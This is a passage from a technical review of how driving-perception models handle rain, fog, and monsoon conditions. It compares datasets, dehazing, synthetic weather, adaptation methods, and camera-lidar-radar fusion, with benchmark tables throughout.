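Shaik and colleagues tested one network, InternImage, after training it on different datasets. IDD is an older Indian dataset recorded in clear daylight.

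| Training images | Score on the same dataset's test images | IDD-AW, all | Rain | Fog | Low light | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| ACDC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| IDD | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| IDD-AW, colour | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| IDD-AW, colour and near-infrared | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

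Near-infrared added 0.04 in rain but only 0.01 in fog. The small gain in fog matches the earlier fog-chamber tests of infrared cameras.

With colour images alone, Safe mIoU was 0.51, compared with an ordinary mIoU of 0.64. Safe mIoU was 0.48 in rain and in low light, 0.47 in fog and 0.28 in snow. The penalty was especially large for pedestrians in rain, lowering their score from 0.48 to 0.15, which suggests that the network often confused them with things quite unlike a person. Pedestrians in fog scored higher, at 0.62 before the penalty and 0.41 after it. In the Swiss result, pedestrian scores were worse in fog than in rain, so it remains unclear from these datasets which condition is harder.

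*ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic* (Shaik, Nagar and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition on the dataset in which eight teams submitted final entries. The winning team, KweenCoders, reached an mIoU of 0.683 and a Safe mIoU of 0.647. The runner-up, using colour images alone, had a slightly higher mIoU (0.685) but a lower Safe mIoU (0.635). The organisers' baseline with near-infrared scored 0.673 and 0.623, so the winner improved the safety score a little more than general accuracy.

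The winner's 0.647 should not be compared with the 0.51 above, because the competition report seems to have swapped the names of two versions of Safe mIoU. One version penalises only mistakes about vehicles and living things, and the other also covers roadside objects. On the broader version, the winner probably scored 0.55. These results are from 2024, and newer models may do better.

### How much of the loss comes from the region?

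The InternImage results help separate the effect of weather from that of region. The network trained on clear Indian roads scored 0.73 on IDD but 0.54 on IDD-AW, a loss of 0.19 within one country. Weather probably explains much of that loss, although the cameras and roads also differed. Training on IDD-AW recovered 0.10. The network trained on Cityscapes lost 0.37, because the weather and the country were both new to it.

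In bad weather in India, a network trained on clear-weather Indian images (IDD) beat one trained on bad-weather Swiss images (ACDC) by 0.05 in rain, 0.04 in fog and 0.08 in low light. It did worse only in snow. The Swiss images did help in fog, where the ACDC-trained network beat the Cityscapes-trained one by 0.06, but the gain in rain was only 0.01. One explanation is that fog looks much the same everywhere, while wet streets in India and Switzerland look very different.

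Part of the regional gap comes from classes missing in the training data. Cityscapes and ACDC have 19 scored classes, and none is for auto-rickshaws, so a network trained on them cannot label an auto-rickshaw correctly even if it outlines one perfectly.

Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2025), in *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models*, found a regional gap with no bad weather involved. Their dataset, UVH-26, has 26,646 images from about 2,800 police cameras in Bengaluru, all taken between 6 am and 6 pm in February, which is in the dry season. The best detector had an mAP of 0.40 after training on COCO, a general collection of photographs, and 0.67 after further training on the Bengaluru images. The comparison included only cars, buses and trucks, so unfamiliar vehicle types such as auto-rickshaws can't explain the gap directly. (This mAP averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to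 0.95, which is stricter than the usual 0.5.)

A car's camera would probably show a smaller gap. The police cameras are fixed and point downward, and Sharma and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to learning this viewpoint. Differences in labelling may also contribute to the gap. UVH-26 separates light commercial vehicles from trucks, so a COCO-trained detector that labels a small goods van as a truck may be scored as wrong.

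### Rain above 50 mm/h

Yang, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *ERF*, provide the most relevant images for monsoon bursts. Between July and December 2023, they drove into storms in Singapore with a camera behind the windscreen and checked the rain intensity at the nearest weather station. Four of their more than 30 recordings were made in rain above 50 mm/h (57, 63, 65 and 76 mm/h).

In lighter rain, the drops on the windscreen were separate and had clear edges. Above 50 mm/h, they merged into sheets of flowing water that distorted the whole view, and in places the road, pavement and buildings were impossible to tell apart. SAM, a general model for outlining objects, could pick out separate drops in heavy rain but not the flowing water. The wipers left a blurred film, and new drops landed on it almost at once. These images support the earlier evidence that water on the glass impairs a camera more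 than water in the air.

Yang and colleagues tested large general-purpose vision models, methods designed for unfamiliar or changed conditions, and methods that use video, and concluded that none could handle tropical storms. The methods tested included Rein, so a method that scores 0.78 on ACDC can still fail in a tropical storm. But the test has only 100 labelled images, from four storms, and its unlabelled images cover about 16 minutes of driving.

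### Do models recognise what they cannot see?

A car could slow down in such rain if its software could detect that its view was poor. ACDC tests this by having each network output a confidence value for every pixel. The network's score improves if confidence is low where annotators could not identify the scene from the bad-weather image alone. DeepLabv3+ scored 0.70 with confidence set to full for every pixel and 0.68 with its own confidence values, so its own values were slightly worse than no warning. Perfectly identifying the unreadable areas would have raised the score to 0.73.

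*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar question for models that combine images and language. Each model receives a real camera image and two overhead pictures, one made from lidar data and one from radar data. It answers multiple-choice questions, such as whether a given sensor can observe an object fully, partly or not at all. The test has more than 13,000 questions based on about 1,300 scenes.

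| Model | Judging what the sensors can observe | Choosing a cautious action | Judging whether a path is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42% | 92% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 99.8% | 72% |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 41% | 99.8% | 79% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 14% | 99.6% | 42% |

Alpamayo-1.5, a model built for driving, chose the cautious action almost every time but was wrong about most of what its sensors could observe. A model that always slowed down would presumably score just as well in the second column, so those high scores are weak evidence that a model recognizes the danger. A real car that slowed down whenever it was uncertain would also be a hazard to the traffic behind it.

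Yan and colleagues report that most models judge observability less accurately in bad weather, but the two best-known, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, show no clear decline. On questions about a single sensor, GPT-5 scored 40% in normal weather, 39% in rain and 38% in fog, while Gemini scored 56%, 52% and 57%. Their main difficulty may be interpreting the sensor pictures at all. Gemini scored 64% on camera questions but only 43% on lidar questions.

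Gemini's lead is somewhat doubtful because the team used Gemini to refine the labels and questions. People then checked the questions, and more than 97% passed in every category. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have successors, which may do better.

### Which roads and weather are missing

Tropical roads are well represented in these datasets, but measured tropical weather is not.

| Dataset | Roads | Weather covered | Labelled images | Rain or visibility measured |
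|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Switzerland | Fog, rain, snow; also night | 4,006 | No |
| IDD-AW | India | Fog, rain, snow; also low light | 5,000 | No |
| ERF | Singapore | Rain above 50 mm/h | 100 | Rain, at the nearest station |
| UVH-26 | Bengaluru, fixed cameras | Not recorded | 26,646 | No |
| BadODD | Bangladesh | Not recorded | 9,825 | No |

For *BadODD*, Baig, Hajong and colleagues (2024) collected smartphone images in nine districts by day and night. Their two detectors reached mAPs of 0.6 and 0.7. The images have no weather labels, so these scores can't be used to measure how much the monsoon affects accuracy, even if some of the images show rain.

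Grading rain afterwards from images is unreliable. Yang and colleagues, for example, describe ACDC's rain as light in their text and as heavy in a table. Large general datasets also have few labelled images of rain or fog. Sakaridis and colleagues found only 213 images in rain and 23 in fog among the 10,000 pixel-labelled images in BDD100K, a widely used driving dataset, and they considered the labels unreliable.

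The mist results don't include visibility. HRNet's 0.75 in Swiss fog could have been measured at a visibility of 500 m or 50 m, so it can't be used to work out a safe speed. IDD-AW includes hilly areas but has no separate score for highland mist. Its single fog score may combine cloud on mountain roads with winter fog on the plains.

None of the five datasets treats heat as a condition or records the temperature of the air, the road or the camera. This gap matters most for thermal cameras, because researchers cannot use these datasets to estimate how many pedestrians a car would miss during thermal crossover.

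## How can a model be trained for weather it has rarely seen?

Training a model on bad-weather images usually works better than cleaning the images and leaving the model as it was. Synthetic fog can supply much of that training, at least when the test fog is also synthetic, but synthetic rain has helped much less on real wet roads. A company can also use unlabeled bad-weather recordings to adapt a trained model. It can let the model keep adapting while the car drives, although the model may then lose the ability to handle conditions that return months later.

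### Clean the image or train on fog?

A dehazer is software that turns a foggy image into an estimate of the clear one. A manufacturer could add one in front of an existing detector and avoid retraining the detector. A fair comparison between dehazing and training the detector on foggy images needs images of the same scene with and without fog. Panwar and colleagues produced such images in a driving simulator. Their dataset, FogDrive, has 666 scenes of 20 seconds each, half of them at night. Each scene has a clear version and three foggy ones, with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m, all with the same labels. The labels cover cars, vans and trucks, but not pedestrians or motorcycles.

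The team trained separate copies of the YOLOv8 detector on clear images and on each density of fog, then tested them on 7,188 images per density. They also tested the clear-trained copy on images processed by three dehazers. These were DCP, a 2009 method that needs no training, and two versions of DehazeFormer, a 2023 neural network. One version was as published, and the other had extra training on FogDrive's own image pairs. The table gives the mAP.

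| Method | Clear | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained detector, no dehazing | 0.692 | 0.561 | 0.459 | 0.272 |
| Same detector after DehazeFormer | – | 0.585 | 0.501 | 0.327 |
| Same detector after retrained DehazeFormer | – | 0.609 | 0.559 | below 0.438 |
| Same detector after DCP | – | 0.627 | 0.557 | 0.438 |
| Detector trained on that density of fog | – | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.647 |

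The best dehazer recovered half the loss in the thinnest fog and about 40% in the thickest. Fog training recovered all of it at 165 and 100 m, and nearly 90% at 50 m. In the thickest fog, the clear-trained detector found 25% of the vehicles on its own and 44% with DCP dehazing, and the fog-trained detector found 59%.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards fog training. Each fog-trained detector was tested at exactly the fog density it was trained on, whereas the detector used on dehazed images had not been trained on any and might have done better if it had. The same formula also generated the fog for both training and testing, so the gain in real fog could be smaller.

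### Why a more accurate image may not help

Researchers usually rate dehazers by how closely their output matches the true clear image. One common score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(255²/MSE)

where MSE is the average squared error in pixel brightness. A gain of 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller error. Another score, structural similarity (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches, and equals 1 for identical images.

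PSNR and SSIM were both poor predictors of detection performance. The retrained DehazeFormer's PSNR was 10 to 13 decibels higher than DCP's at every fog density, yet the detector did no better with its output than with DCP's. At 165 m, DCP's output had a lower SSIM than the untreated foggy image (0.648 against 0.746), but it raised the detector's mAP from 0.561 to 0.627.

DCP works by estimating how much fog lies in front of each part of the image. In clear outdoor scenes, most small patches contain a pixel that is almost black in at least one colour. Airlight brightens that pixel, so its brightness indicates the share of the object's light, t, that still reaches the camera. DCP then runs the fog equation backwards:

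J = A + (I − A)/t

Dividing by t stretches the contrast, which sharpens outlines but often distorts the colours. The distortion lowers both scores, but Panwar and colleagues argue that outlines matter more than colours for detection.

The averaging also hides errors that matter for driving. A distant car might cover only 300 of the 1.2 million pixels in a FogDrive image. A dehazer that erased the car completely would hardly change its PSNR.

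No dehazer can recover detail that the camera did not record. For the dark coat in the earlier example, dividing by t turns a camera error of 2 brightness levels into an error of 22 levels.

A trained dehazer may fill such gaps with whatever was common in its training images. Pollak and Menon collected 10,067 pairs of real images with two cameras side by side, one of them behind a small box of fog. In one scene, the network they trained on these pairs removed a post entirely and painted part of a brown patch green. They explain that posts like this one were rare in the training images and lawns were common. A detector placed after this network would have no chance of finding the post. (The box also differs from road fog in that near and distant objects fade equally.)

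### How could fog improve the score?

The detector trained on fog with 100 m visibility scored 0.716, compared with 0.692 for the clear-trained detector on clear images. Panwar and colleagues suggest this is because FogDrive labels vehicles only up to 100 m away. At that visibility, even the farthest labelled vehicles remain faintly visible, while the fog fades the buildings and trees behind them that could confuse a detector. At 50 m visibility, the fog hides many labelled vehicles and the score drops.

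The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it, which they could have done by fading only the background. They also give only one score for each detector, so part of the 0.024 difference may be chance. The result doesn't mean that driving in fog is easier, because the score excludes vehicles more than 100 m away, and a car at motorway speed may need more than that distance to stop.

### One model for all fog, or one for each density?

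The results above come from a separate detector for each density. Panwar and colleagues also tested whether one model could learn several densities together. They used two 3D vehicle detectors, one working from lidar alone and the other from lidar and cameras. The table gives the mAP at visibilities of 165, 100 and 50 m.

| Fog in the training data | Lidar only | Lidar and cameras |
|---|---|---|
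| 165 m | 0.913 / 0.888 / 0.755 | 0.879 / 0.843 / 0.761 |
| 50 m | 0.896 / 0.845 / 0.764 | 0.854 / 0.832 / 0.776 |
| All three, small set | 0.928 / 0.874 / 0.783 | 0.893 / 0.865 / 0.750 |
| All three, large set | 0.916 / 0.892 / 0.758 | 0.908 / 0.857 / 0.724 |

A mixed training set gave the best score in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the lidar-and-camera detector in the thickest fog, where training on that fog alone scored highest and the large mixed set came last. More data helped little there, probably because the simulated lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 m. The large mixed set did make the positions of detected vehicles up to 4 cm more accurate.

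Most of the differences are small, and they are hard to trust because, for every score, the team picked the version of the model that did best on the test images. The small mixed set also contained 20% more scenes than the single-density sets, so the paper's statement that mixing requires no extra data is not quite right.

Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, recommend training a separate model for each fog density. They added synthetic fog at four densities to real images from Waymo's public dataset, using 8,100 images for training and 4,800 for testing. They trained one YOLOv12 detector on clear images and one on each fog density. In the thickest fog, the detector trained on clear images found 7.6% of objects, and the one trained on that density found 23.2%.

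This is consistent with the FogDrive result, because the 0.076 belongs to the clear-trained detector and Chaar and Weidl tested no mixed model. Their result supports training on fog in general, since two detectors trained on thinner fog found slightly more objects in the thickest fog (0.242 and 0.254) than the one trained specifically for it. The table gives the mAP for every combination, with their fog coefficients converted to visibility.

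| Training images | Clear | 100 m | 50 m | 33 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.424 | 0.338 | 0.255 | 0.188 | 0.141 |
| 100 m | 0.407 | 0.397 | 0.358 | 0.311 | 0.267 |
| 50 m | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.358 | 0.327 | 0.293 |
| 33 m | 0.336 | 0.357 | 0.347 | 0.324 | 0.295 |
| 25 m | 0.268 | 0.295 | 0.293 | 0.282 | 0.265 |

The detector trained at 100 m visibility scores within 0.03 of the best in every column, so a set of five models would gain very little over this one. Chaar and Weidl suggest that three models might be enough.

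Training on the thickest fog probably works poorly because many labels mark objects that are no longer visible in the image, so the detector learns to draw boxes around plain grey. At 25 m visibility, an object 50 m away keeps 0.25% of its contrast, which is less than one brightness level out of 255.

A mixed model also seems safer on a mountain road. A car with several models has to estimate the visibility and switch between them, and in patchy mist it may have to switch within one bend. If it kept using the clear-weather model at 50 m visibility, its mAP would be 0.255 instead of 0.358. Still, a manufacturer should test a mixed model separately in the thickest fog, where FogDrive's results disagree.

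### Removing rain from images and lidar scans

Cleaning images has worked even less well in rain. In *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles*, Hnewa and Radha (2020) tested three neural networks that remove rain from images. They used real rainy images from BDD100K, sorted by hand because some images tagged as rainy showed dry weather. They then used two detectors trained on clear images to find vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and signs.

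| Images | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.445 | 0.526 |
| Rain, untreated | 0.390 | 0.494 |
| Rain, after DDN | 0.378 | 0.479 |
| Rain, after DeRaindrop | 0.363 | 0.467 |
| Rain, after PReNet | 0.343 | 0.444 |

All three networks made detection worse, and the worst of them harmed YOLOv3's detection more than the rain did. Hnewa and Radha found that the networks smoothed away the edges of objects along with the rain. The networks had also learned mainly from images with synthetic rain drawn over them, often of scenes with little movement. Synthetic rain looks quite different from real drops on a moving car. Newer networks may do better, but the FogDrive results suggest that a more convincing image would not be enough.

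Lidar is easier to clean in principle because a false point from a raindrop is a separate measurement that software can delete. Raisuddin and colleagues tested this on their sprinkler recordings. The most precise network caught 97% of all rain points, and 97% of the points it deleted were rain. DSOR, a statistical filter that deletes points unusually far from their neighbours, caught only 49% of all rain points, and only 26% of the points it deleted were rain.

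The network's figures may overstate how well it would work on a real road. The sensors and objects stood still on one track, and the labelling software counted any point above the road as rain unless it lay in the box around a known object. A network could learn this rule instead of what rain looks like, and might then mistake the points from a fallen branch for rain and delete them.

### Does artificial rain look like rain?

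Critics of synthetic training images often object that models learn the simulator's artifacts from them. Results for DSOR, a lidar filter, illustrate the problem. In simulated heavy rain, DSOR removed nearly all the rain points, and 79% of the points it removed were rain. In heavy rain from sprinklers, it removed 39% of the rain points, and only 27% of the points it removed were rain. Raisuddin and colleagues expect a further, smaller gap between sprinklers and natural rain.

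Most older methods for simulating rain in camera images draw falling streaks over a clear image, although reflections and water on the glass can do more harm. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds reflections to clear street images. It first estimates how far away each pixel is and where the ground lies. It then mirrors the scene onto the road and adds rippled puddles, fog, and finally ten layers of streaks that get fainter with distance. In a survey of 77 people, it ranked as the most realistic of four methods.

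They then trained SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel, on Cityscapes images with about 9% rainy ones mixed in, and tested it on ACDC's images of real rain. The mIoU was 0.426 without synthetic rain, 0.388 with an older type of synthetic rain, and practically unchanged at 0.427 with the new type.

The synthetic rain mainly improved recognition of roads and pavements. When its share reached 30%, SegFormer's IoU rose by 0.10 for roads and 0.13 for pavements, and a second network gained about twice as much. Results for rare classes such as buses and bicycles tended to get worse. Telling a wet road from a pavement is useful, but the risk to cyclists is a serious drawback. Tijink and colleagues also retrained an object detector on the synthetic rain and found no consistent gain.

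By comparison, training on real bad-weather images from the Swiss ACDC dataset raised HRNet's mIoU in rain from 0.45 to 0.78. The networks and the amount of bad-weather data differ, but the gap is too large to ignore. Drops on the windscreen probably explain some of it, because they are common in the ACDC images and the new method doesn't simulate them.

The objection seems stronger for rain than for fog. Simulating fog in daylight takes only one equation and a distance for each pixel. A convincing image of rain must also include the drops on the glass, the film left by the wipers and the reflections of lights outside the picture.

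Adding more streaks to an image to simulate monsoon rain also doesn't reproduce the sheets of water on the windscreen in the Singapore storms. *RainSD* (Jeon, Seo and colleagues, 2023) used BDD100K to make labelled images with rain of up to 100 mm/h. An equation converts the intensity into a number of streaks, so "100 mm/h" describes how many streaks the software drew. A neural network then blends the rainy style into a clear image.

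### Generated weather video

Video generators offer another way to get the missing effects, because they can learn them from recordings of real weather. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, adapted a video model from Nvidia called Cosmos to turn a sunny drive into a rainy, foggy or snowy one. They had no pairs of videos showing the same drive in both kinds of weather, so they worked backwards:

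1. They took a real bad-weather video and used an image editor to make its first frame look clear.
2. A second model extended the clear look to the rest of the video, guided by outlines and distances.
3. They trained the generator to turn this imitation clear video back into the real bad-weather one.
4. The partly trained system then made better clear versions, and they trained it again on those.

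Only the clear-weather half of each training pair is artificial, so the generator learns to produce weather from real examples. Its output includes drops on the windscreen, moving wipers and splashes from tyres.

The main danger is that the generator also changes the scene. If it moves a lane line or removes a pedestrian, the original labels become wrong and a detector trained on the video learns to make mistakes. Ning and colleagues therefore rewarded the generator for keeping lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in place. The average overlap between these objects before and after translation rose from 0.54 to 0.69. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from the software that outlines the objects, but 0.69 is low for videos meant to reuse exact labels. The team measured how realistic the videos looked but did not train a detector on them.

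Nvidia's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) added generated clips to the training data of a system that locates lanes in three dimensions. Adding them to 2,000 real clips improved the system's score by 6% overall and by up to 9.4% in fog. The overall gain was largest with the fewest real clips, so the method may suit a company entering a new region. *AutoAWG* (2026) reports a smaller gain for object detection, about 2 points of mean average precision (mAP). That figure covers sunny, rainy and night scenes together, so the improvement in rain is unclear.

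The weather that matters most here is also the hardest to generate. *AutoWeather4D* (2026), which combines conventional graphics with a video generator, lists heavy fog and splashes from vehicles among its remaining difficulties. A generator trained on videos without rainfall measurements also can't reliably produce rain at a specified rate, such as 80 mm/h.

Waymo uses simulation to train and test its driving software, including for bad weather, according to *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its newest simulator, which Waymo (2026) calls the Waymo World Model, generates matching camera and lidar data. Published examples include a flooded street with floating furniture and a tropical road covered in snow. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* explains that the simulator can produce scenes no Waymo car has recorded because it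 builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge range of videos. The examples show how varied the scenes are, but not whether a lidar in a real flood would return the same points or whether training on the scenes makes a car safer.

### Adapting a model without new labels

Recording a monsoon is much cheaper than labelling it by hand, and domain adaptation makes use of the unlabelled recordings. The most common method uses pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions:

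1. Train the model on labelled clear images.
2. Run it on unlabelled rainy images and keep only the predictions it is confident about, say above 90%.
3. Treat these as correct labels, and continue training on them together with the labelled clear images.
4. Repeat with the improved model.

Training a model on its own confident predictions can go wrong because some of them may be false. If the model is 95% sure that a headlight's reflection on the road is a car, the next round of training reinforces the error. A pedestrian it misses counts as background, so it learns to ignore similar pedestrians. Many systems reduce the problem by using a second copy of the model to produce the labels. This copy changes slowly, for example by moving its weights 0.1% of the way towards those of the trained copy at each step, so a few bad images have little effect.

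A clear image of the same place can make the pseudo-labels for a rainy image more reliable. The model labels the clear image, where it makes fewer mistakes, and software transfers the labels for roads, buildings and signs to the rainy image. The software has to correct for small differences in camera position and leave out vehicles and people, which will have moved. A bus that crosses the same mountain pass every day could collect such pairs cheaply.

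A model can also learn to handle fog in stages, from light to dense. It first trains on clear images and synthetic light fog, then generates pseudo-labels for images of real light fog, trains on those, and moves on to denser fog. Chaar and Weidl's results suggest why small steps help. At 50 m visibility, their detector trained on clear images found 20% of the objects, while the one trained on fog with 100 m visibility found 30%, so it would supply about 50% more correct pseudo-labels.

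Another approach, adversarial adaptation, aims to make a detector represent clear and rainy images in the same way. A detector first converts an image into features, which are numbers that describe its content, and then uses them to find objects. Adversarial adaptation adds a classifier that predicts from the features whether the image was clear or rainy. Training makes the classifier more accurate, but a "gradient reversal layer" flips the sign of the correction signal before it reaches the part of the detector that computes the features. That part therefore learns to produce features that make the classifier less accurate. Training on labelled clear images keeps the features useful for finding objects.

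In the version that Hnewa and Radha tested, one classifier processed the whole image and another processed each possible object. This raised Faster R-CNN's mAP in real rain only from 0.390 to 0.392. The score for pedestrians rose from 0.326 to 0.349, but the score for traffic lights fell from 0.205 to 0.192. Training on clear images that a neural network had translated into rainy ones gave an mAP of 0.391. Both methods beat de-raining, but they recovered at most a small part of the accuracy lost in rain.

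A better starting model has probably helped more than any of these techniques. Rein and SoMA, two of the best methods on ACDC, start with a vision model pretrained on a very large and varied collection of images and adjust only a small part of it for driving, so it keeps most of what it learned. This approach can't replace missing information, and Rein still failed in the Singapore storms. In the tests by Tijink and colleagues, the detector that gained nothing from synthetic rain was also built on a pretrained model of this kind.

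### Adapting while the car drives

Test-time adaptation changes the model during use, without labels and often without the original training images. Many versions adjust only the layers that rescale the network's internal numbers. Suppose that in clear weather one of these numbers averages 100 with a spread of 20, and the layer subtracts 100 and divides by 20. A value of 120 then becomes 1. If fog raises the average to 150 and shrinks the spread to 5, an equally unusual value is 155, which the old settings turn into 2.75. When the layer recalculates the average and spread from recent images, 155 becomes 1, which matches the scale the rest of the network was trained on.

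Other versions also push the model towards more confident answers. If it gives a 60% chance that a patch is road and 40% that it is pavement, a small update moves it closer to 100% road. This works when the model is already right most of the time. In thick fog, the same update may only make wrong answers more confident, and a car that slows down when confidence is low would then drive too fast.

*CD-Buffer* (2026) tested an adapting detector in synthetic fog that cycled between visibilities of 50, 75 and 150 m for ten rounds, and the method remained stable throughout. In the main tests, it scored 68 out of 100 at 150 m visibility and 45 at 50 m, so a large gap remained despite adaptation. It scored 63 in synthetic rain of 200 mm, presumably per hour. That fits the earlier formula, which gives a visibility of nearly 300 m for the drops in the air alone.

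Methods are improving slowly. *Continual Adaptation* (2025) beat the previous best method by 0.5 and 1 percentage points in simulated driving with changing weather.

### Forgetting from one monsoon to the next

*AcTTA* (2026) describes how repeated small updates gradually overwrite what a model learned in its original training. It criticises other studies for measuring only how well a model copes with the newest conditions. According to *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025), how to use earlier versions of a model to prevent this overwriting is still an open problem.

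*SloMo-Fast* (2025) argues that resetting the model to its original state from time to time, an obvious safeguard, backfires when conditions return in cycles. A car that adapts to night and resets during the day has to start over when night returns. Monsoon rain arrives in bursts and mist in patches, so a car on a hill road could lose its adaptation several times in an hour.

The yearly cycle is harder because monsoons are so far apart. A taxi in Mumbai that drove ten hours a day and updated its model every second would make almost nine million updates between October and May, nearly all of them in dry weather. *CD-Buffer* includes ten rounds of fog, too few to show much about drift over millions of updates. A car could store a separate set of adjustments for each kind of weather and reload the rain set when the rain returns, but it would need to recognise the weather correctly.

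Retraining outside the car avoids much of the risk. The company collects recordings from the fleet, trains the model on old and new weather together, and tests it on a fixed set of images from every season before sending it to the cars. HRNet's results with mixed training showed that a model can learn about rain without forgetting dry roads. The drawback is delay. If collecting, labelling and testing take four months, a model retrained on one monsoon reaches the cars after that monsoon has ended, and its first real trial comes the following June.

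## How much do additional sensors help?

Additional sensors help most when the weather disables one sensor and leaves another working. In recordings from Korean roads, adding radar to lidar raised the detection score for cars by 0.03 in fog, 0.07 in rain and 0.11 in heavy snow. But an extra sensor can make detection worse if the software keeps relying on it after water or mist has blocked its view.

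### Early, middle and late fusion

Suppose a pedestrian stands 40 m ahead on a hill road where visibility is 50 m. The camera records a smudge with 9% of the contrast the pedestrian would have in clear air, the lidar returns at most one or two points, and the radar returns a weak but steady echo. Sensor fusion can combine these readings into one estimate of the scene at an early, middle or late stage of processing.

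Early fusion combines the sensors' raw measurements. For example, software can mark the radar echo from a pedestrian on the camera image before a network detects objects, so that the network can use the echo together with the smudge that the pedestrian leaves in the image. The sensors have to be aligned precisely, because an error of 1 degree moves the echo by 0.7 m at a distance of about 40 m, which is more than the pedestrian's width.

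In middle fusion, a separate network turns each sensor's data into features, usually arranged on a shared overhead map of the road. Another network then combines the features in each square of the map and detects objects. Most of the systems described below work this way.

Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor's data and merges the resulting lists of objects. *Radar Enlighten the Dark* (2023) describes both middle-fusion and late-fusion systems that combine camera and radar. Late fusion is easy to test and keeps working if one sensor fails, but it discards faint evidence before the lists are merged. If the camera's detector rejects a faint smudge, no camera evidence remains to support a radar echo from the same object.

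### Why fixed weights fail

A simple late-fusion rule averages the two detectors' confidence:

score = w·camera + (1 − w)·radar

Suppose a car multiplies the camera's confidence by 0.7 and the radar's by 0.3, adds the results, and reports a pedestrian when the score exceeds 0.5. On a clear day the camera's confidence is 0.9 and the radar's is 0.6, which gives a score of 0.81. In fog the camera's confidence falls to 0.05 while the radar's stays at 0.6, so the score drops to 0.22 and the car misses the pedestrian. Changing the weights to 0.1 for the camera and 0.9 for the radar would raise the score to 0.55 and restore the detection. But a metal drain cover on a clear day could produce the same two readings, and then the camera's low confidence would be correct. The best weights depend on how well the camera can see at that moment.

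The same problem affects position. The usual method weights each sensor by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. If the sideways error is 0.1 m for the camera and 0.5 m for the radar, the camera gets 96% of the weight. If fog shifts the camera's estimate by 1 m and the weights stay fixed, the combined estimate is wrong by 0.96 m, which could place the pedestrian outside the lane. Raising the camera's σ to 1 m cuts its weight to 20% and the error to 0.2 m. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends this kind of adjustment so that performance declines gradually in bad weather.

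Middle fusion can fail more abruptly. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested BEVFusion, a well-known network that combines cameras and lidar, in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* Its mAP was 0.669 with both sensors, 0.562 without the cameras and 0.000 without the lidar. A camera-only detector scored 0.326 on the same scenes, so the images still contained useful information. BEVFusion came to depend on lidar during training, and the empty lidar features disrupted the shared map.

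Randomly switching off sensors during training raised BEVFusion's score without lidar only to 0.121 and lowered its normal score to 0.561. Zhang and colleagues got better results by first training a separate camera path and then teaching the network when to use it. Their version scored 0.328 without lidar, about the same as the camera-only detector, and 0.683 with both sensors.

Bad weather usually lowers scores less than a dead sensor does. In the heaviest simulated fog, the original BEVFusion still scored 0.500, compared with 0.554 for the new version. In the heaviest simulated rain, the original scored 0.374 and the new version 0.440. A score of zero is therefore a risk when the lidar is broken or completely covered, but it is a poor guide to performance in ordinary mist.

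### Estimating which parts of an image are usable

Assigning a single weight to a whole camera when fusing sensor data is often too crude. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) points out that a water droplet spoils only a small patch of pixels.

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, describe a system that estimates the reliability of each part of the camera image. It adds a camera to an existing lidar and radar detector. The training works as follows:

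1. Keep the lidar and radar networks as they are, and sort the camera recordings into clean, partly blocked and completely blocked.
2. Find the place in the image that corresponds to each point in the lidar and radar data. Compare the two sets of features there, on a scale from 0 (opposite) to 1 (identical).
3. Train the comparison to give values near 1 for clean images and near 0 for completely blocked ones. Applied to a partly blocked image, it then gives high values where the view is clear and low values behind snow or water.
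4. Allow for small alignment errors by searching a window of 5 × 5 positions and keeping the best match.
5. Use these values as labels to train a small network that predicts reliability, R, from the camera features alone.

On the road, the system needs only the small network from the last step. It multiplies the camera features at each position by 0.2 + 0.8·R before combining them with the lidar and radar features. The camera features keep their full strength at a fully reliable position (R = 1), 60% of it at R = 0.5, and 20% at a blocked position (R = 0).

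Park and colleagues tested the system on recordings from *K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022), a Korean collection of 35,000 scenes with camera, lidar and 4D radar data. The table gives average precision for saloon cars, with predicted and labelled boxes compared as seen from above. The middle column shows a system with a camera but no reliability estimate.

| Weather | Lidar and radar | Plus camera | Plus camera with RAF |
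|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.768 | 0.798 | 0.820 |
| Overcast | 0.886 | 0.835 | 0.882 |
| Fog | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.939 |
| Rain | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.826 |
| Sleet | 0.593 | 0.592 | 0.630 |
| Light snow | 0.809 | 0.857 | 0.885 |
| Heavy snow | 0.538 | 0.584 | 0.604 |
| All | 0.775 | 0.786 | 0.820 |

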